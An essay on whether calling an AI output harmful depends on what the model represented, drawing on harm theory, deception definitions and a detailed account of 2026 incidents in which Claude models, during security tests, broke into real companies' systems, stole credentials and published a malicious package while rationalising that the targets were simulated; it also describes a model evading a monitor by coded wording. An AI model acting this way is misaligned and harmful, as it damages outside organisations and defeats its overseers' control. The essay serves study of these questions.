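# Whether judging AI outputs as harmful requires knowing what the model represented

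## The question and two cases to judge

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives bad advice or enters a computer without permission, a safety researcher, a court, a regulator or the developer's own staff may have to assess what happened. Eventually one of them asks what the system knew. People judge a nurse who knowingly gives a patient poison differently from one who believes it is medicine. Moral philosophy, law and the technical study of language models all bear on whether that difference applies to AI systems, and to which judgments about them.

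Researchers can only partly read what happens inside a language model, and they disagree about much of what they find. If calling an output harmful requires knowing what the model represented, an assessor may therefore wait a long time to reach a verdict that could otherwise be based on the output and its effects. Whether it requires this depends largely on what "harmful" means, because people use the word for what happened to the victim, for the quality of the act and for the fault of whoever did it.

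### Three verdicts

Harm concerns the victim, wrongdoing concerns the act, and blame concerns the agent. An output harms a person if it leaves her worse off than some comparison. Philosophers disagree over the right comparison, which may be how she would otherwise have fared or a normal level of well-being. An agent does wrong when it does what it ought not to do, whether or not anyone suffers for it. To blame an agent is to hold it at fault, which is more than saying that it caused the outcome. On most accounts, blame requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what it was doing.

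In ordinary life, judgments about harm, wrongdoing and fault often differ. A doctor prescribes a standard drug to a patient with an allergy that no test could have revealed. The drug harms the patient, but few people would call the prescription wrong. A drunk driver who gets home without touching anyone has done wrong but harmed nobody. A small child who releases the handbrake of a parked car may cause a lot of damage and has done something he ought not to do, but hardly anyone would hold him at fault as they would an adult.

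AI systems add a further difficulty because several parties contribute to any one output. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, quoted the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who asked "who is ultimately responsible?" if an autonomous agent causes harm. Eriksen takes the harm as given and asks only who is to blame. The candidates include the developer, the firm that built the environment the system ran in, and the person who wrote its instructions. People disagree about whether the system itself belongs on the list.

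### Outputs, representations and beliefs

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate values are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. A small program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Many current models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model that works as an agent also writes commands. A surrounding program carries them out and feeds the results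 back to the model as more text. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and history.

This description doesn't mention knowledge, so an assessor who asks what a model "knew" has to say what would count as knowing. The least demanding notion is representation. A representation is an internal state of a system that carries information about something and is used to produce the system's behaviour. The bend of the metal strip in an old thermostat qualifies, since it varies with the room's temperature and switches the heating. In a language model, the obvious candidates are patterns in the activations. A pattern that varies with whether a pictured mushroom is poisonous, and that helps determine what the model writes about it, represents whether the mushroom is poisonous.

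Belief requires more. In the functional sense, a belief is a representation that something is so, which guides many different behaviours in a consistent way. Having one does not imply consciousness. A woman who believes that the ice on a pond is thin walks round it, calls her dog back and refuses to bet that it will hold. The thermostat's strip guides only one behaviour, so it does not count as a belief. A model would believe, in this sense, that a mushroom is poisonous if the same representation shaped its answer about eating the mushroom, its choice of recipe and its description of the symptoms to expect, not just one of them.

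An epistemic state is broader still. It consists of the possibilities an agent considers open and how probable the agent considers each one. Some authors also include the agent's preferences. A person unsure whether a gun is loaded may have no settled belief either way, but she has an epistemic state, and a judge may care a good deal whether she thought the chance it was loaded was one in two or one in a million.

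Researchers don't yet know how faithfully a model's chain of thought reports the states behind its answer. The chain of thought is tempting evidence of what the model represented because it reads like a person thinking aloud, but it is also an output, produced token by token like any other. This uncertainty bears directly on the best-documented recent case.

### The Claude incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching the records of its own security tests. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the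 internet. Across six of them, which it grouped into three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by publication, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in a fictional scenario, and the participant has to break in and fetch it. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that its environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it might look for the flag. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. Neither company knew this until the review. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and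 monitoring used with Claude in public, because such tests are meant to measure what the underlying model can do.

Anthropic pointed out that test environments commonly include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is no clear evidence that the target lies outside the simulation. Press accounts differed on how to describe what happened. Nolan wrote that the models "broke out" of their environment, while Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not escaped. "Escape" suggests a barrier and an agent aware of crossing it, but Claude went through an open connection that, according to its prompt, did not exist.

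On 9 September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which gave more detail on the models' reasoning. The company's researchers reread the transcripts, stopped them at intermediate points to question the models, and reran the models from chosen points with edited text. The three models differed in what they took to be real and how they responded to it.

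Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models, accounts for four of the six runs. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one. After failing to get the flag from its intended target, the model found the real company online and attacked it, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the three incidents. In the run that Anthropic's researchers examined most closely, the model also deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and in two of them it then argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the runs on the grounds that the system was real.

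Opus 4.7 was apparently right that its target was real, so any mistake it made concerned permission. Anthropic found that when researchers questioned the model at points throughout the attack, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation to access the system 75% of the time. Asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to it. Taken at face value, these answers show part of what the model believed. But they are hard to reconcile with its answers when the researchers asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model conceded every time that it did not.

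The reruns support the same conclusion. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of reruns from the unmodified transcript, and in about 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure dropped to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read content, without trying to alter data or get past a login. When the operator explicitly prohibited access, the figure was zero. An assessor who asked only whether the model represented the company as real would therefore have missed the effect of permission on its behavior.

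In the one run involving Claude Mythos 5, the model set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most of their Python software. Early in the run, after settling on this plan, it wrote in its reasoning that the registry might be real. If so, going ahead would be a real attack on outsiders, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then argued itself out of this doubt. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

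The model then spent most of the session getting an account at the registry, which included looking for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thought that a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that the exercise was no longer confined to a simulation. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. One was a security company's scanner, through which the model obtained credentials that let it into the company's database. The model did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package. When automated scanners began to install its code, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

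The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic has not named. The environment ran each target machine for only 24 hours, so the model's assigned target shut down partway through the run, and the model searched for it. It then spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing and debating whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Acting on that conclusion, it scanned about 9,000 targets, assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' assigned targets, and broke into one organisation's systems. On Anthropic's reading, it assumed its actions were harmless because nothing it touched was real. It later found a real company's name in an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, declared it out of scope and stopped without being prompted.

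That last step looked reassuring in July. For the September study, researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, and Anthropic reported that it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. The fact that the model stopped during the incident is therefore poor evidence that it would usually stop if it saw the same name again.

In July, Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run within a week. The transcript is now public, and Anthropic announced its release in the September study. That study also disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that another episode, in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of Mythos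 5, is separate because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four intrusions. The investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which the parties can extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, and METR has access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which is separate from the investigation of the intrusions, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no findings from the investigation, so nearly everything known about what the models took to be real still comes from Anthropic.

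### Two answers in one post

Anthropic's July post gives two different answers to whether judging the models requires knowing what they represented. One of its lessons is that the difference between aligned and harmful conduct is "dependent on the model's understanding of its situation." (In AI research, an aligned action is one that fits what the system's developers and users intend.) If so, an assessor cannot classify the upload to PyPI without first establishing what Mythos 5 thought PyPI was. But the company also wrote that the lengths the model went to in that upload fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed about its environment". By that standard, an assessor can criticise the conduct without establishing what the model believed.

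The two statements may be about different things. The first contrasts "harmful" with "aligned", so "harmful" there describes the quality of the act. It can hardly describe what the three organisations suffered, because the post reports the stolen credentials and exposed data as facts, without making them depend on what the model understood. The second statement is also about the act, or perhaps the agent, but it relies on the evidence the model had rather than what the model actually believed. Anthropic did not say which verdict it meant in either statement.

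Anthropic's overall classification did depend on what the models believed. In July, the company classified the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this justification, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The researchers now thought that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards the conclusion that let it continue, and they judged its conduct reckless. They also reported weak evidence from activation-based methods that its stated confidence did not match its internal state.

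Between July and September, Anthropic revised its view of what the model knew and believed, and its judgment of the model became much harsher. The account of the 15 systems and the security company's database hardly changed in that time. This is some evidence that assessors' verdicts depend partly on what the model represented, but it doesn't settle whether their reasoning is sound. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

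### The mushroom case

What Claude represented during the incidents is disputed, although its outputs are on record. An invented case lets us stipulate what the model represented and see which verdicts change.

A user sends a chatbot a photograph of a wild mushroom and asks whether it is edible. The mushroom is poisonous, but the chatbot answers "edible", and the user eats it and falls ill. On a scale from 0 to 1, her welfare is 0.2 after the poisoning and would have been 0.9 if she had not eaten the mushroom. The case has three versions, which differ only in what the model represented.

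- In version A the model represents the mushroom as poisonous and calls it edible all the same.
- In version B the model misidentifies the mushroom. It represents it as an edible species, and its answer agrees with that representation.
- In version C there is no stable answer to report. Researchers put the same photograph and the same question to the model ten times, and it answers "edible" in 6 samples and "poisonous" in the other 4. The user happened to receive one of the six.

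In every version, the user sees the same word on her screen, eats the same meal and suffers the same illness. An assessor could not tell from a log of her conversation which version had occurred. Asking the model again might reveal version C, but telling A from B requires some evidence about the model's internal states, or about how it answers other questions on the same photograph. Most people would call version A a lie and version B a mistake, but version C has no such familiar name.

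## Judging harm from outputs and their effects

The woman who ate the mushroom is equally ill in all three versions of the case. Most philosophical accounts of harm look at the person affected and compare how her life went with how it might have gone. They cover harm caused by floods and falling rocks as well as by people, so an assessor can use them without a theory of what goes on inside a chatbot.

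### The counterfactual comparison

The best-known of these is the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*. On this account, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the closest one is the one most like ours. In the mushroom case, an assessor has to work out how the woman would have fared if the chatbot had not answered "edible". If she would have thrown the mushroom away and stayed well, the answer harmed her. The assessor needs some knowledge of the woman and of mushrooms, and has to judge events that never happened and so are not in any log.

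The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of "harm". In the ordinary sense, bad luck or a natural disaster can harm people by defeating their interests, such as an interest in staying healthy, and an earthquake does enormous harm. In the usual legal sense, a person is harmed only when someone invades her interest by acting negligently or perversely. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, builds on this distinction and defines a harm as an event in which someone's interests are "wrongfully set back". He wants a concept that helps to decide when a speaker may be silenced, and on his account a student whose feelings suffer in an open discussion has been hurt but not harmed.

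The woman's illness is a setback to her interests, however one judges the chatbot's answer. The counterfactual account does not cover whether the answer also wronged her.

### Difficulties with the comparison

The comparison gives strange results when something else was about to cause the same damage, which philosophers call preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which few people would accept. Similarly, suppose that a friend was about to tell the woman, wrongly, that the mushroom was edible. She would have eaten it even without the chatbot,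 so the simple comparison implies that the chatbot did not harm her.

It can also be hard to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit him. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them for himself. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet Bradley finds it implausible that Batman harmed him. A chatbot that declines to help with a tax return is in much the same position as Batman. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, even if only a little. If the Joker harms Robin, he does so by depriving him of the clubs, and he does that only by changing Batman's mind. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so it harms him too. Hanna suspects that many people resist this conclusion because they more readily call an act harmful when they think it wrong or badly motivated.

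Hanna's discussion also complicates any attempt to leave the agent's mind out altogether. An agent's state of mind has no direct place in the definition of harm, but it can help determine what would otherwise have happened. For example, whether Robin would have received the clubs if Batman had not changed his mind depends on how firm Batman's intention was. If Batman wavered for selfish reasons, he might well have kept them anyway.

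The choice of baseline can also affect whether an output counts as harmful. In the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, it sounds natural to say that a customer who leaves nothing has harmed the waiter. In much of Europe it does not, although the waiter misses out on the same money. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott analyzes suffering harm as being caused to be worse off relative to some contrast. Alastair Norcross concluded that whether an act counts as a harm at all depends on the context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and maintains that moral theorists can go on classifying some acts as harmful without qualification. For a chatbot's answer, possible baselines include a correct answer, a refusal and the woman's own guess if she had no chatbot.

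Because of these problems, Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" in 2012 and proposed that philosophers replace it with less problematic concepts. An assessor could follow his advice in the mushroom case without losing much, by recording how far the woman's welfare fell and what the chatbot ought to have answered. But the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act refers to "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, by Beckers and colleagues' count, and classifies systems as high-risk partly by the harm they may do. Someone has to apply those clauses, which is a practical reason to repair the concept.

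### A definition with a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues describe a situation with a causal model made up of variables, such as what the chatbot answers and whether the woman eats the mushroom, and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. One variable is the outcome for the person concerned, and each possible outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. The assessor also sets a default utility, below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions.

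- The actual outcome has a lower utility for her than the default.
- There is an alternative action such that what the agent did, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition tests for causation by replacing the action with the alternative while holding some of the other variables at their actual values. If the better outcome then follows, the action was a cause. This test handles preemption. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead when it hit him. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Similarly, the woman's friend did not say anything. If the friend's silence is held fixed, a correct answer from the chatbot would have kept the woman well.

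In the golf case, whether Batman has harmed Robin depends on the default. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, so the default is that he doesn't get them. His outcome is no worse than that, so Batman has not harmed him. But suppose that Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him a set at the start of every season. The default then plausibly includes the clubs, in which case Batman has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. It also means that people who disagreed about harm before will now disagree about the default, and the definition gives no general method for choosing one.

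In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it within eight seconds. It could alert its driver, Bob, but its design gives drivers ten seconds to react. The car steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is injured. His utility is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is no injury and 0 is the worse injury from a collision, so the car harmed him if the default utility is 1. The manufacturer can answer that doing nothing would have been worse. For such cases the paper adds a stricter notion, under which an action strictly harms someone only if the alternative it is compared with would not have left them even worse off. Bob answers that he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him, and with that option in the causal model, the car strictly harmed him too. The two sides disagree about Bob's driving and about which options belong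 in the causal model, but neither side has to find out what the car represented.

In a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here d is the default utility, u(o) is the utility of what happened, and u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome the alternative would have produced. If there are several alternatives, the assessor uses the one that gives the largest harm. Taking the minimum ensures that an agent isn't held responsible for a shortfall it could not have avoided. If the customary tip is $20 and a customer has only $5, she does not harm the waiter by leaving all of it. If she leaves $1, she harms him by the difference between $5 and $1, not between $20 and $1.

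### A definition with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, stay closer to the original comparison. In place of a default level of welfare, the assessor chooses a default action, for instance giving a patient no treatment. She then compares what happened with what would have happened under the default. Since she can't observe the second of these, she averages over the possibilities:

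harm = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

The action taken is a, the default action is ā, and x is the context, such as the patient's medical history. The outcome that occurred is y, and y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of y\* given everything that actually happened, and U is the person's utility. Because of the maximum, only alternatives in which the person would have done better count.

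Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover unaided, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, yet Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. However, 40% of all patients survive because of treatment 2, compared with 30% for treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, and a decision-maker who gives extra weight to harm will choose treatment 1.

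Beckers and colleagues analysed the same treatments and got different figures. They compared each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment, and took being cured as the default outcome. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those who would have died of the disease anyway.

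| | Patients who survive | Harmed, Richens and colleagues | Harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Each group has criticised the other's baseline. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that their default is only a point of comparison, which the assessor can change with the question. They find it odd to call treatment 1 harmful because another drug would have worked better for some patients. Most people would call it less effective. They also describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. If the officer swims out, one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier, and if he stays, another will. The officer stays, and Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that he harmed the soldier.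 The first sharpshooter did not fire, and if the definition holds that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. This looks like a defect, since no rescue could have succeeded. But Richens and colleagues avoid such results partly by letting the assessor choose which causal paths to count, and that choice also needs a justification.

Neither definition depends on whether the officer knew about the sharpshooters. Richens and colleagues note that the agent in their framework may be "entirely unaware of the user's preferences". The assessor, however, needs a causal model, the person's utilities and a baseline, which are demanding requirements. The two treatments produce identical survival statistics, so outcome records cannot distinguish them without some knowledge of the patients and the drugs that explains why patients died. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. An AI system that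 pursues an objective based on outcomes alone will, after certain changes in its environment, favour actions that do more harm than necessary, even if its developers retrain it in the new environment.

### The verdict on the mushroom

Suppose that if the model had answered "poisonous", the woman would have thrown the mushroom away, and her welfare would have been 0.9 instead of 0.2. With a default utility of 0.9, Beckers and colleagues' formula gives min(0.9, 0.9) − 0.2 = 0.7. With "poisonous" as the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The result is the same in all three versions because neither formula uses what the model represented as an input.

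Judging the harm requires facts about the woman. If there was a one-in-five chance that she would have eaten the mushroom despite a warning, Richens and colleagues' figure drops to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If she was certain to eat it whatever the chatbot told her, both figures are 0 because the answer made no difference.

Hanna's complication could still cause trouble for an assessor who uses the closest possible world as the baseline, because that assessor has to predict what the model would have written instead of "edible". In version B the model took the mushroom for an edible species, so it might have written "yes, you can eat that", and the woman would have been no better off. In version C it could easily have written "poisonous". The assessor would then have to conclude that the stable error in version B did less harm than the unstable one in version C, which is absurd. Both formal definitions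 avoid this because the assessor specifies the alternative instead of predicting it from the model's dispositions. That is a good reason to name the baseline in an incident report.

### Harm done and expected harm

The figure of 0.7 is the harm done, which an assessor can calculate once the woman has fallen ill. A developer deciding whether to release the chatbot has no such outcome to measure and needs the expected harm instead. This is calculated by multiplying the harm in each possible situation by the probability of that situation, then adding the results. The calculation requires deciding whose probabilities to use.

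Suppose a grader who can't identify the species thinks there is a 30% chance that the mushroom is poisonous, and that eating an edible one would do the woman no harm. For him, the expected harm of answering "edible" is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For a mycologist who recognises the species as poisonous, it is 0.7. If the model put the chance of poison at 1%, the expected harm by its estimate would be 0.007. Each calculation is correct given the probabilities used, but only the last depends on the model's internal state. An assessor who wants to know how dangerous the answer was should use the best-informed estimate available, which will seldom be the model's. The model's own estimate may still matter a good deal in deciding how much to blame the model.

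In version C, an assessor can estimate expected harm from outputs alone. If the 6 "edible" answers in 10 samples are typical, the expected harm of asking the model is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 0.7 for a model that always answers "edible". Ten samples give only a rough estimate, but the assessor can improve it by taking more. Once a user has acted on the answer "edible", the harm is 0.7 with either model.

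The baseline affects expected harm too. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her completely or kills her. Suppose the risk of death is one in ten. If full health is the default, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1. For a patient who has got used to the medication, 0.5 may be the better default. Then the medication causes no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.05, although the surgery still has the higher expected utility.

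Very small probabilities of harm raise a separate problem, which developers cannot avoid if their systems answer millions of questions. Beckers and colleagues imagine a case in which driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, but most people who know this still want a car that drives at the limit. Multiplying harm by probability favours the slower car. They suggest replacing each probability with a weighted one, so that an assessor can treat a tiny risk as zero. They also warn that people can give tiny risks too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result. How much weight to give a rare injury is a policy question that looking inside the system would not answer.

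### How developers grade outputs

Developers can't trace the effects of every answer, so in routine testing they mostly grade the text. They start from a hazard taxonomy, a list of the kinds of content they regard as dangerous. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains a widely known one as part of its AILuminate benchmark, with twelve categories that include violent crime, self-harm, hate and specialised advice. Testers put prompts to a model, and an automatic evaluator checks whether each answer violates the standard for its category. Classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard work similarly. They take the prompt and answer together and label the answer "safe" or "unsafe", with the hazard category if it is unsafe.

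These grades estimate expected harm, and the list of categories already reflects how likely each kind of output is to cause it. A classifier can mark bomb-making instructions as unsafe even if nobody has been hurt. It can err by flagging a harmless answer or by passing a dangerous one. Developers measure both kinds of error against labels that people or other models have given to a set of test answers, so a published accuracy figure shows how well the classifier agrees with those labels, not how well it predicts injuries.

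OpenAI has also moved part of its safety training toward judging outputs. In August 2025 it described a method called safe-completions, which it had used for GPT-5. Earlier safety training taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which works badly when a student and an arsonist ask the same chemistry question. Safe-completions training rewards answers that are as helpful as possible while remaining safe. The reward depends on what the model writes rather than on a guess about the user's intentions, and the developer does not need to establish what the model believed when it wrote the answer.

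However, text alone leaves out many facts that determine whether an output is harmful. A classifier that receives only the question "Is this edible?" and the answer "Yes" cannot catch the error without the photograph and the ability to identify the species. In other cases the missing fact concerns the user. Advice to take ibuprofen for a headache helps most people but can cause bleeding in someone with a stomach ulcer. A plan for a three-day fast may do a healthy adult little harm but endanger a person recovering from anorexia. If the user has not mentioned her condition, even a perfect reading of the model's activations would not reveal it, because they would be the same as for a healthy user who sent the same messages.

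Richens and colleagues' formula includes such facts in the context x. An evaluator can often judge harm better by finding out who uses a system and what happened to them than by studying the system. Averages can mislead, because an answer that does almost no harm across all users may seriously harm a small group. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the total whenever the average harm in an identifiable group exceeds the general average by more than a set amount. Someone has to name the groups beforehand, which also requires knowing about the users.

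### Whether "harmful" already implies fault

A critic could reply that judging harm only from outputs and their effects ignores what "harmful" ordinarily means. In ordinary speech the word is a reproach, which presupposes that someone did something wrong. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes Joseph Raz as holding that if an action causes harm, it follows from the meaning of the words that the action is prima facie wrong, or wrong unless something justifies it. If Raz is right, an assessor cannot decide whether an output was harmful without first examining the act, and perhaps the agent.

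Bradley answers, and Hanna agrees, that a boulder harms the person it falls on in the same way whether it came loose or someone pushed it. The pusher's intentions affect how much we blame him but don't change the injury. Beckers and colleagues also note that natural events cause harm, and that harm, unlike blame, need not have a moral dimension. Raz could accept all of this, since his claim is about actions and boulders do not act. But even for actions, his claim is too weak to support the critic. In a case like that of the doctor whose patient has an undetectable allergy, Beckers and colleagues think it clear that the doctor harmed the patient, although she did what was morally preferable. Raz can add that the injury counted against prescribing the drug. Neither statement implies that the doctor was at fault or depends on what she knew.

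Feinberg's legal sense of harm is more demanding because it requires someone to have invaded the victim's interest, so an assessor who uses it must examine the conduct as well as the injury. Anthropic seems to have had a similar sense in mind in July 2026, when it made the line between aligned and harmful conduct depend on what the model understood. But Feinberg's examples of invasion include negligence, and people are often negligent about things they do not know, so even this sense of harm does not require the agent to have represented the danger.

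Many people will still feel that version A of the mushroom case is more harmful than version B, even though the woman loses 0.7 in both. The tendency to moralize harm would explain this. In version A the chatbot also told her something it represented as false, and an assessor who objects to that is objecting to a lie.

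## Lies and deception, where the speaker's beliefs are part of the act

The definitions of some acts include a state of mind, so an assessor cannot identify those acts from their effects alone. A man who leaves a restaurant with someone else's umbrella has stolen it only if he knew it wasn't his. Lying also depends on a state of mind, so an assessor who calls version A of the mushroom case a lie is making a claim about what the chatbot took to be true.

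### What makes a statement a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of lying from the philosopher James Mahon. A speaker lies if she states something she knows or believes to be false and intends the listener to accept it as true. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead meets only the first condition. The definition does not require that the statement be false or that anyone believe it. A witness who thinks the traffic light was red and swears that it was green has lied even if it was in fact green.

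*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. By this definition, a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone. A speaker can also deceive without lying. If the chatbot had replied that people have eaten wild mushrooms for thousands of years, it would have said something true, but the woman might still have concluded that hers was safe.

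A speaker is honest when her statements match her beliefs, and truthful, in the sense used here, when her statements match the facts. Ren and colleagues use a third term, accuracy, for beliefs that match the facts. A teacher who sincerely tells her class that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is honest, but her statement is untruthful and her belief is inaccurate.

By Mahon's definition, the chatbot made an error in version B of the mushroom case and did not lie. Version A could be a lie, but only if the model's representation of the mushroom as poisonous amounts to a belief and the model intended the woman to accept its answer. In version C, there is no settled belief for the answer to contradict.

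### Functional tests for belief and intention

Some researchers keep the mental conditions and specify what behaviour would satisfy them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of the variables in a situation, including the agents' decisions, with arrows showing which variables affect which. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if three conditions hold:

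- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about the claim.
- S does not believe the claim.

The definitions of belief and intention refer only to how agents behave. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over another. In the paper's example, S can defend or retreat, and T can attack or hold back. If S is weak but defends to keep T from attacking, and T wrongly believes that S is strong, then S has deceived T. We can conclude this without knowing anything about S's subjective experience.

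In the mushroom case, the claim is that the mushroom is edible, and the decision is the woman's decision to eat it. Version B fails the third condition because the model believed the claim. Version A meets the second and third conditions, so whether it counts as deception depends on the model's intention. A tester could rerun the conversation with a note that the user has already thrown the mushroom away. If the model still answers "edible", it probably didn't give that answer to get her to eat the mushroom. Version C may also count as deception, because the third condition requires only that S lack the belief, not that S believe the opposite. On this definition, a chatbot with no view about the mushroom could deceive the woman, although it could not lie to her.

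Intention is hard to establish even with such tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The second explanation becomes more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. The paper also discusses a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think this could be planned concealment or a reflex, and that only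 further experiments could show which.

### Judging truth or effects instead

Other researchers drop the mental conditions. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a standard of truthfulness that requires AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", roughly statements that a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. An assessor can check the statement against the facts and judge negligence by comparing the system with others of its generation. The chatbot's answer is false in all three versions of the mushroom case, but whether it was negligent depends on how reliably current systems can identify the species.

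Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The system doesn't need to have the goal of producing false beliefs, as long as those beliefs are systematically related to an outcome involved in its training or functioning. For example, a chatbot trained on user ratings might tend to tell foragers that they have found something good to eat, because foragers like to hear it.

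*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls (2025)* offers a similar definition, which requires that the false beliefs change people's actions in the system's favour. It presents this definition as a complement to intention-based accounts, which it still considers essential when a system's goals are explicitly adversarial or its reasoning suggests strategic manipulation.

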